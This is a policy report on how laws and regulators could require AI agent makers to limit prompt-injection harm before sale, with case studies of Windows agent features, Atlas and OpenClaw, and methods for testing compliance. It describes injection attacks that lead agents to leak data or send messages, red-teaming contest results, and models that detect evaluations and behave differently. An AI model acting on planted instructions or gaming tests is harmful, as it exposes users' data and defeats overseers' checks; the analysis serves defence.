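The United States has no general law on how secure software must be before it is sold. The nearest substitute is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive and unfair business practices. In 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, which had advertised its routers and cameras as secure although they contained fixed passwords and well-known flaws. The 2019 settlement required D-Link to plan for threats, test its products for vulnerabilities before release and accept outside assessments every two years for a decade. In 2020 the FTC settled with Zoom, which had claimed to offer end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could decrypt customers' meetings.

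These cases would give the FTC a reasonable basis for action against a maker that claimed its agent "stops" prompt injection. An advertisement could also mislead if it quoted only the result against a weak attacker when the maker knew that a stronger attacker had done far better. But the FTC would have a much weaker basis for action against a maker that said nothing about security.

The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The harm from prompt injection seems hard to avoid, since the office manager did nothing wrong and had no way to detect the attack. Proving that harm occurred is more difficult. In the D-Link case, a judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified any consumer the flaws had injured. If the FTC has to identify injured consumers first, it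 can't do much before a product is sold.

Federal agencies are no longer generally required to buy software only from makers that attest to following secure development practices. The White House budget office introduced that requirement after a 2021 executive order, and CISA published the attestation form in March 2024. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter version, under which CISA would have checked the evidence behind the attestations, but President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. The budget office withdrew the general requirement in January 2026. Each agency now decides what assurance to demand and may still use the form. The form covered how a company developed software and didn't mention prompt injection, so the end of the requirement matters less for AI agents than for the wider idea that a large buyer can set minimum terms.

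Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The Illinois law is also the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

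These laws leave out most of what concerns an agent platform. They bind companies that train the largest models, so a platform maker that rents a model is exempt. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A prompt injection that empties a few thousand mailboxes would normally fall far below that threshold. The law's cybersecurity provisions concern the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so they don't cover an agent that gives away customers' files.

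### The laws side by side

| Law or code | Who must comply | Security before sale | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products, including installed software | Annex I, including no known exploitable vulnerabilities | December 11, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resistance to manipulation by third parties | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
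| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including cloud software | No direct requirement; liability for harm from defects | December 9, 2026 |
| UK product security law | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | No shared default passwords; published contact and update period | April 29, 2024 |
| UK AI code and EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Threat assessment and limited permissions | Code: January 2025 |
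| US consumer protection law | Most businesses | No false security claims or unfair practices | In force |
| US federal purchasing rules | Suppliers to agencies that ask | Whatever assurance the agency demands | January 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Large developers of frontier models | Published plans for catastrophic risks | January 2026 in California; January 2027 in the others |

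## Which obligations should apply before an agent is shipped

The EU's guidance requires makers to sufficiently address the risk of prompt injection before sale, but no law or standard yet defines what counts as sufficient. A set of duties could define it, and the argument for such a set has five premises.

1. A maker shouldn't sell a product with a known exploitable weakness when a reasonable remedy exists.
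2. No remedy removes prompt injection from an agent that reads strangers' text.
3. A maker can limit the harm that a hijacked agent does.
4. A maker that could limit this harm at reasonable cost, but doesn't, fails its customers in the same way as one that ignores an available fix.
5. For some uses, the harm that remains after every available limit is still too great.

If all five are true, a maker has to limit the harm and shouldn't sell the agent for uses where the remaining harm would be unacceptable.

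### How well the premises hold up

The first premise depends on the word "reasonable". Hardly anyone would excuse a new website that is open to SQL injection, because the fix is easy. Rewriting old C code is far more expensive, and CISA and the FBI only asked makers for a plan. The premise therefore covers remedies that cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

Some makers accept the second premise. Anthropic (2026) wrote in comments to NIST that no model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs. That prediction could be wrong, but the argument requires only that no remedy exist on the day of sale. If a reasonable one appeared later, makers would have to adopt it under the first premise.

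To support the third premise, Anthropic compares two agents that fall for the same prompt injection. One runs in a tight sandbox with few tools. The other has broad access to files and stored credentials, so its failure can do far more damage. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a filing from the think tank FDD, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) likewise blame most agent failures on authority the agent should never have had, but they give no count to support "most".

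Limits work better on an agent's actions than on the text it writes. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) point out in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that an injection can corrupt a written summary without breaking any rule that code could check. The mail assistant's maker can stop it from writing to strangers, but can't guarantee that its summary of a supplier's email is accurate.

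The fourth premise is the most disputed, because strict limits also make an agent less useful. Anthropic argues that if people had to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. It also wrote in March 2026 that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking agents. A maker might conclude that it can put off strict limits until attacks on agents arrive.

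Anthropic concludes instead that a quiet period is the time to build defences. This is more convincing, because it is much easier for a maker to set a cautious default before launch than to remove a feature customers rely on. But this argument only justifies limits that leave the product useful. It is a stronger argument for blocking payments to unknown accounts than for tracking every piece of data through every task.

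For the fifth premise, someone has to decide for which uses the remaining risk is too high. David C's practical test is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. No maker would let a stranger search the office manager's mailbox and send messages from it. If the assistant could write only to existing contacts, the stranger could still cause trouble, but many firms might accept that. Nobody should accept a stranger having access to an agent that can change the dose on a hospital's infusion pumps.

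The deployer often chooses how an agent is used, so the maker can't rule out every bad use. But the maker can decide what to advertise, which connections to offer and which actions its code will block. Forbidding hospital work in the terms of use would not be enough if the maker also sold a connector for hospital equipment.

### What governments and industry have asked for

The Australian-led guidance of May 2026, issued by six agencies, is the most cautious. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be dropped or done with something less risky than an agent.

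A firm that followed this advice couldn't use the mail assistant, because the firm's mailbox contains bank correspondence. Yet makers sell office assistants for this kind of work. The guidance's chapters for developers and vendors recommend logging by default and agents that stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. But these recommendations aren't conditions of sale, and the central advice concerns what organisations do with agents after they get them. The advice is sound for a cautious organisation, but it leaves small employers with the security work that secure by design was meant to spare them.

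NIST sought public comment on agent security through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which was open from January 8 to March 9. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 comments, while Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted just over 80 substantive ones in their guide to the filings, *Securing AI Agent Systems*. NIST's overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that these threats are holding back adoption, and that established security practices need adapting.

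Many filers wanted at least one deterministic layer outside the model. Perplexity, which sells an AI browser, wants this layer to make its decisions without relying on a language model (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale AI risks, argues that a second AI model can supplement such a layer but never replace it, because whatever deceives the first model may deceive the second (Mallah, 2026, *NIST RFI Response*). Security companies that sell such controls have an obvious interest in recommending them, so Perplexity's support is more telling, since the limits would apply to its own products.

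Trade associations mostly wanted guidance to stay voluntary. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which worked best. Two banking associations asked for guidance that favours no particular technology. CCIA (2026), another technology industry group, wanted the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and leave the design to makers, as aviation regulators increasingly do.

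A duty to limit harm can be written as an outcome, which addresses the reasonable worry that rules will freeze designs while agents are changing quickly. For example, a rule could say that a stranger's text can't make the assistant write to a new address without the user's approval. That would let the maker choose whether to use a fixed plan, labelled data or a simple list of contacts. CCIA's argument therefore supports duties of this kind, although CCIA would also want proof that existing laws leave a gap before anyone adopted new ones.

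The record of CISA's voluntary pledge is discouraging, and Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that voluntary standards stay voluntary. They expect courts to treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and buyers and insurers to demand it. If they are right, makers will face binding rules even if these duties are voluntary on paper. With an explicit duty, makers would at least know the rules before a customer is harmed.

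Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that a standard can become a barrier to entry. Several companies want their own method of identifying agents to become the standard, and the winner would gain a lasting advantage. This is a good reason not to require a particular identity system in a baseline.

ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents small developers, asked NIST not to assume that every company has a compliance department. It wants the strictest expectations reserved for agents with the most authority. A small company selling an agent with limited authority would then face lighter expectations, but one whose agent reads thousands of mailboxes would not.

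### Eight duties

The following baseline draws on these proposals and on existing rules.

| Duty | Precedent | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Name the worst case | An engineering method for critical infrastructure | Maker |
| Least privilege by default | A long-standing principle of computer security; Annex I of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Maker and tool suppliers |
| Risky combinations off by default | CISA's secure by default; Meta's Rule of Two | Maker |
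| A deterministic layer | Lists of permitted tools, already common in agents | Maker |
| Logs of what the agent read and did | CISA's pledge; Annex I | Maker builds them, deployer keeps them |
| An off switch with rollback | The six agencies' guidance | Maker and tool suppliers |
| A support period | British product security law; the Cyber Resilience Act | Maker, by contract with the model developer |
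| A statement of residual risk | Britain's AI security code | Maker |

Developers should have to identify the worst outcomes an agent could cause before they ship it. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method in which engineers start with unacceptable outcomes, trace the paths that lead to them, and remove those paths from the design. Siskind and colleagues want to apply this method to agents, but concede that it works best for clearly defined scenarios. The developer of a general assistant could object that they can't foresee all its uses.

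The maker can work out the worst case without foreseeing specific attacks. If it assumes that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, the worst case depends on the agent's tools and permissions, which the maker can list. The list should cover what each tool could do as well as what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

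**Least privilege by default.** An agent should start with only the access its task requires. The six agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's normal work.

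Anthropic objects that an agent meant for any task needs broad access. Li and colleagues add that very detailed permissions are hard to write and maintain. These are good arguments against a long, fixed list of permissions for each product, but access can also expire when a task ends or be limited within a single tool. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay only known suppliers or read only messages about invoices. Anthropic suggests limits like these, but notes that the protocols connecting agents to tools support them unevenly. Tool suppliers therefore share the duty to make such limits possible.

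An agent shouldn't ship with all three of these turned on by default: access to private data, access to text from strangers, and a way to act or send data out. Hayum and colleagues expect that most users won't take manual steps to secure an agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, also treats unsafe configuration as a critical class of risk.

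The maker should ask about each connection separately and keep its other limits in place afterwards, because users may switch everything on at the first prompt and the maker could then blame them. A maker might also fear losing customers to a competitor whose product does everything from the first minute, which is a reason to apply the duty to all makers at once.

An agent should ship with a **deterministic layer**, ordinary code that prevents each worst case the maker has named, whatever the model outputs. Li and colleagues list simple examples, such as limits on how many payments or deletions an agent can make in a given time. They consider deterministic defences the most mature kind, and many products already use them.

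A maker could install such a layer with poor rules and claim to have complied. Hayum and colleagues stress that the protection is only as good as the rules people write, and Claude Code's approval check, which let "ping" through, shows how one mistake can defeat the protection. Tying the layer to the named worst cases helps, because the maker then has to identify the code that prevents each one. Some rules will still be wrong, so somebody has to test them.

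**Platforms should log what the agent reads and does.** Mallah writes that consumer agents largely lack tamper-evident logs that users can read, and calls this "an implementation gap, not a technical barrier". The six agencies say that an agent shouldn't be able to write to its own logs, and that deleting them should require a person's approval.

Privacy is the main difficulty with logging. A full log of what the mail assistant read would be a second copy of the mailbox, and some business customers choose suppliers that promise to store nothing. Hayum and colleagues suggest keeping data about an agent's behaviour for perhaps 30 days, without the content, but an investigator couldn't find the stranger's hidden passage in that data.

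A better compromise would be a log that points to each email and stores a digital fingerprint of it, so that an investigator could check that nobody had changed the original. The maker would need to store full copies only of things that may disappear, such as web pages, and could keep them for a short time under the customer's control.

**An off switch with rollback.** Mallah wants users to have one place to stop any agent, cancel all its credentials and review everything it has done. Unless the credentials are cancelled, an attacker who has copied them could keep using them after the agent stops.

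The six agencies use "rollback" to mean returning an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. Undoing what the agent did is harder, and Mallah concedes that nobody can recall a sent message or a settled payment. The maker can delay such actions instead. The assistant could hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, prepare payments for someone to approve, and move deleted files to a recycle bin.

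An off switch is also useless to someone who, like the office manager, doesn't know about the attack. The maker therefore needs its own switch to disable a feature for all customers when it learns of an attack.

The maker should state a support period during which it will close newly found attack routes and retest the agent when the model changes. A maker that rents its model can't promise that the same model will be available in five years, but it can commit to maintaining the limits in its own code and require the model's developer to give notice before withdrawing a model.

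When support ends, the agent should lose its riskiest powers. Mallah borrows this idea from nuclear safety, where engineers design a plant to enter a restricted state when something fails. An unsupported mail assistant might still find messages but no longer send them. Customers would dislike losing a feature they had paid for, so the maker should tell them before they buy when support will end.

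The maker should give buyers a statement of residual risk before they buy. CCIA warns that compulsory public disclosures could give attackers a roadmap, and ACT has a similar concern. The statement doesn't have to include the exact wording of a successful injection, which would help an attacker a lot. It can still disclose facts that would help an attacker little, such as a mail assistant's ability to write to existing contacts.

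### Matching the duties to what the agent can reach

Applying all eight duties to every chatbot would be wasteful. ACT, Anthropic and Mallah all want expectations to rise with an agent's powers. Hayum and colleagues list ten factors that affect an agent's risk, including its memory, its input channels and whether its actions are reversible. A security team could use all ten, but a small developer needs a shorter test, and the simplest is to ask what the agent could do if an attacker controlled it.

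| The worst a hijacked agent could do | Example | What the maker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the user | A chatbot that answers from public documents | A named worst case, a support period and a statement of residual risk |
| Damage work that the user can restore | A coding agent in a sandbox, with no secrets and no way to send data out | The above, plus least privilege, a deterministic layer, logs and an off switch with rollback |
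| Leak private data, spend money or contact others | A mail assistant, or a browser agent logged in to the user's accounts | All eight, plus approval for important actions that nobody can undo |
| Endanger lives or essential services | An agent that controls hospital equipment | No sale for this use unless ordinary code rules out the worst case |

A company's size doesn't affect the level, because a stolen mailbox is just as valuable when a small firm made the agent. But small firms could meet the duties more cheaply if operating systems provided ready-made sandboxes and permission screens, and if NIST published the templates that ACT asked for.

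An agent can also change level after the sale. If a user connects a mailbox to an assistant that previously read only public documents, the product should apply the stricter limits automatically. Otherwise a maker could sell an agent under the looser limits and leave customers to add the connections that make it dangerous.

Makers can learn more about an agent's risks by releasing it gradually. Anthropic first offered Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to about a thousand subscribers. It added safeguards based on what it learned before opening the product to all paying customers, and still called it a research preview in March 2026. A small trial limits the number of people an attack can harm, but it also gives criminals little reason to attack. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when millions of people use the product.

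### Three releases judged by the baseline

None of these duties applied when Microsoft, OpenAI and the developers of OpenClaw released their agents, but checking those releases against the duties shows whether the baseline separates careful products from careless ones. The table covers the four duties that are easiest to judge from public information.

| Duty | Windows agent features | Atlas | OpenClaw |
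|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege by default | Partly | Partly | No |
| Risky combinations off by default | Yes | No | No |
| A deterministic layer | Partly | Partly | Optional |
| A statement of residual risk | Yes, but incomplete | Yes, but incomplete | Yes, but incomplete |

In November 2025 Microsoft gave testers a version of Windows 11 in which agents could work with files in the background. The feature was off until an administrator turned it on. Each agent had its own account and a separate workspace, so the operating system could limit its access. Microsoft warned on its support page that text planted in a document could make an agent steal data or install malware.

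This release was careful in most respects but would not have met the whole baseline. Once the feature was on, agents could read and change files in six personal folders, including Documents, which often holds private files, and Downloads, which often holds files from strangers. Microsoft's warning about stolen data implies that data could still leave the computer. The administrator's choice also applied to everyone who used the computer.

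In December 2025 Microsoft changed the design so that an agent had to ask before opening those folders. The change brought the design closer to least privilege, although a user who wants help with a document will probably say yes. Limiting where an agent can send data after it reads a private file would protect users more.

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 with an agent that couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. OpenAI also warned that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from websites where the user was logged in.

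But from the start, the agent could visit any website while logged in to the user's accounts, which was the most dangerous combination. Logged-out mode was optional. The agent paused on some sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching, but this didn't protect every account. OpenAI's automated attacker got the agent to send a resignation letter, which suggests that no fixed limit prevented a stranger's email from triggering a message from the user's account. Under the baseline, OpenAI would have had to make logged-out mode the default and use code to block the agent from sending messages without approval.

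OpenAI has since trained the agent to resist more attacks. In February 2026 the company began labelling some features in Atlas and its other products as carrying elevated risk. It also gave business customers of ChatGPT a Lockdown Mode, which restricts the tools an attacker could use to get data out. The baseline calls for this kind of limit, but customers have to switch Lockdown Mode on.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects a model to the files on a user's computer and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, created it, and it became hugely popular in late January 2026. By default, the owner's sessions ran commands directly on the computer, and the sandbox was optional. Li and colleagues note that plug-ins ran with all the privileges of OpenClaw's central program.

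OpenClaw's central program had a sensible default: it accepted connections only from the same computer unless the user changed the settings. The documentation also stated that no set-up was perfectly secure. But an agent that can read private files, receive outside messages and run commands belongs in the third row of the table of risk levels, and OpenClaw would have failed the requirements for that level because it left most of the protection to its users.

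Malicious add-ons also appeared in its marketplace, ClawHub. The security firm Koi reported 341 on February 1, and Siskind and colleagues report 824 out of about 10,700, or nearly 8%. Some of the worst problems did not involve prompt injection. Li and colleagues describe a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker run code on a user's computer after a single click, without involving the model. A maker has to meet the ordinary requirements of secure software as well as the eight duties.

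The project fixed that flaw, and in February ClawHub began scanning add-ons for malware. Scanning catches known malicious code more easily than harmful instructions written in plain English. Steinberger joined OpenAI the same month and announced that a foundation would take over the project.

It is also unclear who owes these duties when a product is given away, as OpenClaw is. Holding volunteers liable for free code could discourage them from publishing it, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But safer defaults would have taken the project little effort. A company that sells OpenClaw as a hosted service or installs it on a device is a maker like any other, so it should have to make the defaults safer before it sells the product, even if it didn't write the code.

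## How a regulator could check compliance

How a regulator should check compliance depends on what the maker has claimed. Suppose the mail assistant's maker claims that the assistant asks the user before it writes to a new address, and that the model ignores 99% of planted instructions. An inspector can check the first claim by reading the code for that step and trying to get round it. Nobody can confirm the second claim that way, because the percentage depends on which instructions an attacker plants.

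### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Example for the mail assistant | Evidence | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control exists | Writing to a new address needs approval from the first day | Source code, and the settings of a fresh installation | Settles the question for that version |
| A control holds | Nothing the model outputs can get a message to a new address without approval | A proof, or a test that sends tool calls straight to the code | Every case the proof covers, or every case somebody tried |
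| The model resists attack | The model rarely follows instructions in a stranger's email | A sample of attacks | An estimate for attacks like those in the sample |

Checking that a control exists takes the least work. Makers rarely show customers their source code, but the Cyber Resilience Act lets national authorities request the internal documentation they need to assess a product. Confirming that a control exists is also the weakest check, because the control can still fail. For example, Claude Code had an approval check, but the "ping" command got through it.

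A conformance test goes further by comparing software with a written specification. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested five protocols, the shared rules agents use to call tools or hand tasks to each other. The researchers turned each specification into a formal model and used a program to search the states the model could reach for breaches of 11 security principles, such as the rule that an agent may not pass on more authority than it has. The program produced the steps that led to each breach, so the researchers could replay them against real software.

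The researchers found 33 violations in the protocols' specifications, and their 42 tests of the reference software and servers confirmed that violations also occur in working code. For example, the Model Context Protocol requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but its reference software did no sanitising at all. Another 20 violations appeared only when they combined protocols. In one, text injected through a tool gave an agent more authority over other agents than anyone had granted it. An inspector who approved each protocol separately would have missed these violations, so a compliance test has to cover the assembled platform.

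A regulator would also need to sort findings as Zheng and Zhang did. They separated breaches of a protocol's mandatory rules from the absence of good practices that the protocol never promised, and set aside findings caused by ambiguous wording or mistakes in their model. A regulator can fairly penalise a maker only for breaking a rule that applied to it. The search covers only small, finite versions of each system, and it can't predict what a language model will do with a stranger's email.

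### What 300 failed attacks prove

A tester can measure whether the model resists attack only by sampling. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the attacks' true success rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, if n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

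If some attacks succeed, the tester can put an upper limit on the true success rate with the Clopper-Pearson method, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues use to bound how often a security tool fails. The limit is the highest rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing so few successes.

| Independent attacks | Upper bound if none succeeds | If one succeeds | If three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
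| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

The number of trials needed to verify a standard rises quickly as the standard gets stricter. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton argued in a filing to NIST that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. Those figures are for reliability in general, but the same arithmetic applies here, and showing 99.999% would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

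The tests of Anthropic's models showed that repeated attacks on one task are seldom independent. A tester might reach 300 attempts by attacking each of ten tasks 30 times. If every attempt on a given task has the same outcome, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

Tests by the US government show the same clustering. NIST's US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026) published them in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Attacks on five tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average when tried once. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose only to 80%, far less than it would have if the attempts had been independent.

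A more serious problem is that attackers don't pick their attacks at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always works and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 97% chance of missing it. The tester would then correctly report a success rate below 1%, but an attacker who finds the wording will succeed every time.

CAISI tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also did well in simulated banking, travel and chat settings they weren't designed for. The model dates from October 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the gap suggests that any test with a fixed set of attacks could understate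 an agent's vulnerability.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 succeeded, a little more than 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but repeated failures show only that the particular people and programs that tried did not succeed. A rule requiring that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed would therefore mean little unless it also specified what the attackers know, how many attempts they get and how much computing power they can use.

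### When a product recognises the test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A simulated mailbox often has invented companies, few old messages and a secret that is implausibly easy to steal. If such signs make a model more resistant to injections, even a large and well-chosen sample will underestimate the risk to customers.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes advice that NIST develop methods for dealing with this. Nobody seems to have measured how much such detection distorts prompt injection tests, so a regulator can't simply correct for it.

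A product can behave differently in a test than in normal use, sometimes by design. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. A regulator could similarly test an agent as it is sold, using an ordinary account with a realistic mailbox. The Frontier Model Forum has asked NIST to enable adversarial testing in highly realistic production environments, which would help regulators do this.

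Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that cheated emissions tests, but a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This is another reason to base approval mainly on controls in ordinary code.

### Seven instruments

A regulator can combine several instruments, none of which is enough by itself. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Instrument | Cost | What it can catch | How a maker could game it |
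|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own declaration | Low | Makers that haven't done the work and won't sign a false statement | Use wording too vague to be false |
| Assessment by an outside body | High | Missing controls and poor documentation | Describe the product or its threats narrowly |
| Adaptive attacks by a public body | High | Attack routes the maker missed | Give the testers a specially hardened version |
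| A written assurance case | Moderate | Gaps in the maker's reasoning | Start from the conclusion and collect only evidence for it |
| A list of components | Low once automated | Flawed libraries and unannounced changes of model | Leave out parts that run on someone else's servers |
| Inspection of logs | Moderate, with a risk to privacy | Attacks that have already happened | Record the agent's actions but not what it read |
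| Market surveillance after sale | Moderate for each product | Products that changed after approval or never met the rules | Treat accounts known to belong to the regulator differently |

### Evidence that the maker writes

A supplier's declaration is weak evidence of compliance if nobody checks it. The US government used an attestation form for suppliers' statements, but the plan to check the evidence behind them never took effect. No public evaluation seems to show whether the forms made software safer.

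A signed declaration still has some value, because a regulator can punish a false statement more easily than a vague promise. The declaration should therefore contain specific claims, such as a list of every route by which the agent can send data out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs on trust in institutions alone.

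In an assurance case, the maker sets out an argument that the product is acceptably safe and attaches evidence to each step. For the mail assistant, the argument would start from each named worst case and identify the code that prevents it. An outsider can then challenge the weakest step without repeating all the maker's work.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. But a safety case can become paperwork that nobody uses. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger, and an official review found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore ask makers what evidence would show that their argument is wrong, and have someone look for it.

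A component list shows only what a product contains. In December 2021, when researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, many organisations didn't know which of their products contained it. One US government department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to list at least the main software components of a product. For an agent platform, the list should also name each model and version, the tools and the companies that run them. The list can't show that any of these resists prompt injection, but an inspector needs it to know what to test and to notice changes.

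### Outside assessment in Europe

The best-known precedent for outside assessment is Common Criteria, an international scheme under which licensed laboratories evaluate the security of products. Makers can influence which threats the evaluation considers. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at a fairly high level in 2002, but the profile used for it assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which excluded determined attackers on the internet. Microsoft continued to fix critical flaws in the product. A mail assistant could pass in the same way if its maker specified that the mailbox would receive only trusted mail.

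The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the American part of the scheme had no performance measures to show whether it worked. The US programme later adopted standard requirements and tests for each type of product, which give makers less room to choose an easy target. Europe should do the same for agents from the start, and the requirements should always cover the threat from text written by strangers.

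Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national governments have been able to appoint outside assessors, called notified bodies, since June 11, 2026. They must aim to have enough by December 11. A shortage can delay compliance deadlines. In 2023 the EU postponed those for many medical devices to as late as 2028, largely because it had too few assessors to process the applications. Finding qualified assessors for AI agents might be even harder, since a body that can examine a firewall won't necessarily employ anyone who can test a language model by attacking it.

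Assessors also need standards that specify what to check. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for standards covering operating systems, browsers, routers and other products. If the final browser standard still omits agents, an assessor could follow it fully without testing a browser's agent against planted instructions.

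The AI Act has separate standards. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, its cybersecurity standard was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, with completion planned for the end of the year. The drafters had not yet incorporated the main published surveys of attacks on agents, and the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. The EU therefore has no agreed method yet for assessing agent platforms, although it has the legal power to require outside assessment of some of them.

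### Public testing in the United States

CAISSI has a method for testing AI agents but no power to inspect a product or stop its sale. For its 2025 tests, it added three dangerous goals for the attacker to AgentDojo: running a program from an unknown web address, stealing all the user's cloud files, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. It published the improved software, so a small maker could run the same tests.

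CAISI also recommended reporting results for each attack goal separately. Its 57% average success rate combined attacks that sent an innocuous email to a stranger with attacks that ran a malicious program, and a maker could improve that average by preventing only the harmless ones. A regulator should base its decision on the worst harm an attack can cause.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a different public contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. Some models failed far more often than others, and the more capable ones weren't always more secure.

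Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. This suggests that a public body could save money by concentrating its experts on the most robust product and reusing their successful attacks as a quick test of the others. A maker would have no excuse if its product failed this test, though passing would be little evidence that a product is secure.

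The researchers came from CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Working with companies gives public testers access and data they might not otherwise get. The same arrangement would be a problem if a regulator used it to decide whether a product could go on sale, because makers would be helping to design the tests of their own products.

American standards work is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 NIST was still asking the public how to assess a particular agent and what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models. Riggs and colleagues list implementation guidance and the promotion of standards among the roles that respondents named for government. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative has invited comments, and the law firm Pillsbury sees more federal attention to agents' identity and security controls.

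The draft of NIST SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), defines terms and classifies attacks. It is meant to inform later standards and assessment guides, so a maker can't pass or fail it. It should at least help laboratories use the term "indirect injection" in the same way when they report results.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a separate White House framework for measuring how well models can hack, which is easy to confuse with checks on platform security. A poor result on those tests would not show that a platform is secure, because a model that is bad at hacking could still give anyone who asks access to the office manager's mailbox.

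A shortage of skilled testers may be the biggest limit on public testing. CISA, the obvious partner for CAISI, is still short of staff after its cuts, and people who are good at attacking agents can also work for the companies that make them. Fees from those companies could pay for testers, as long as the regulator rather than the company chooses who does the test.

### Assessors inside the companies

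Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

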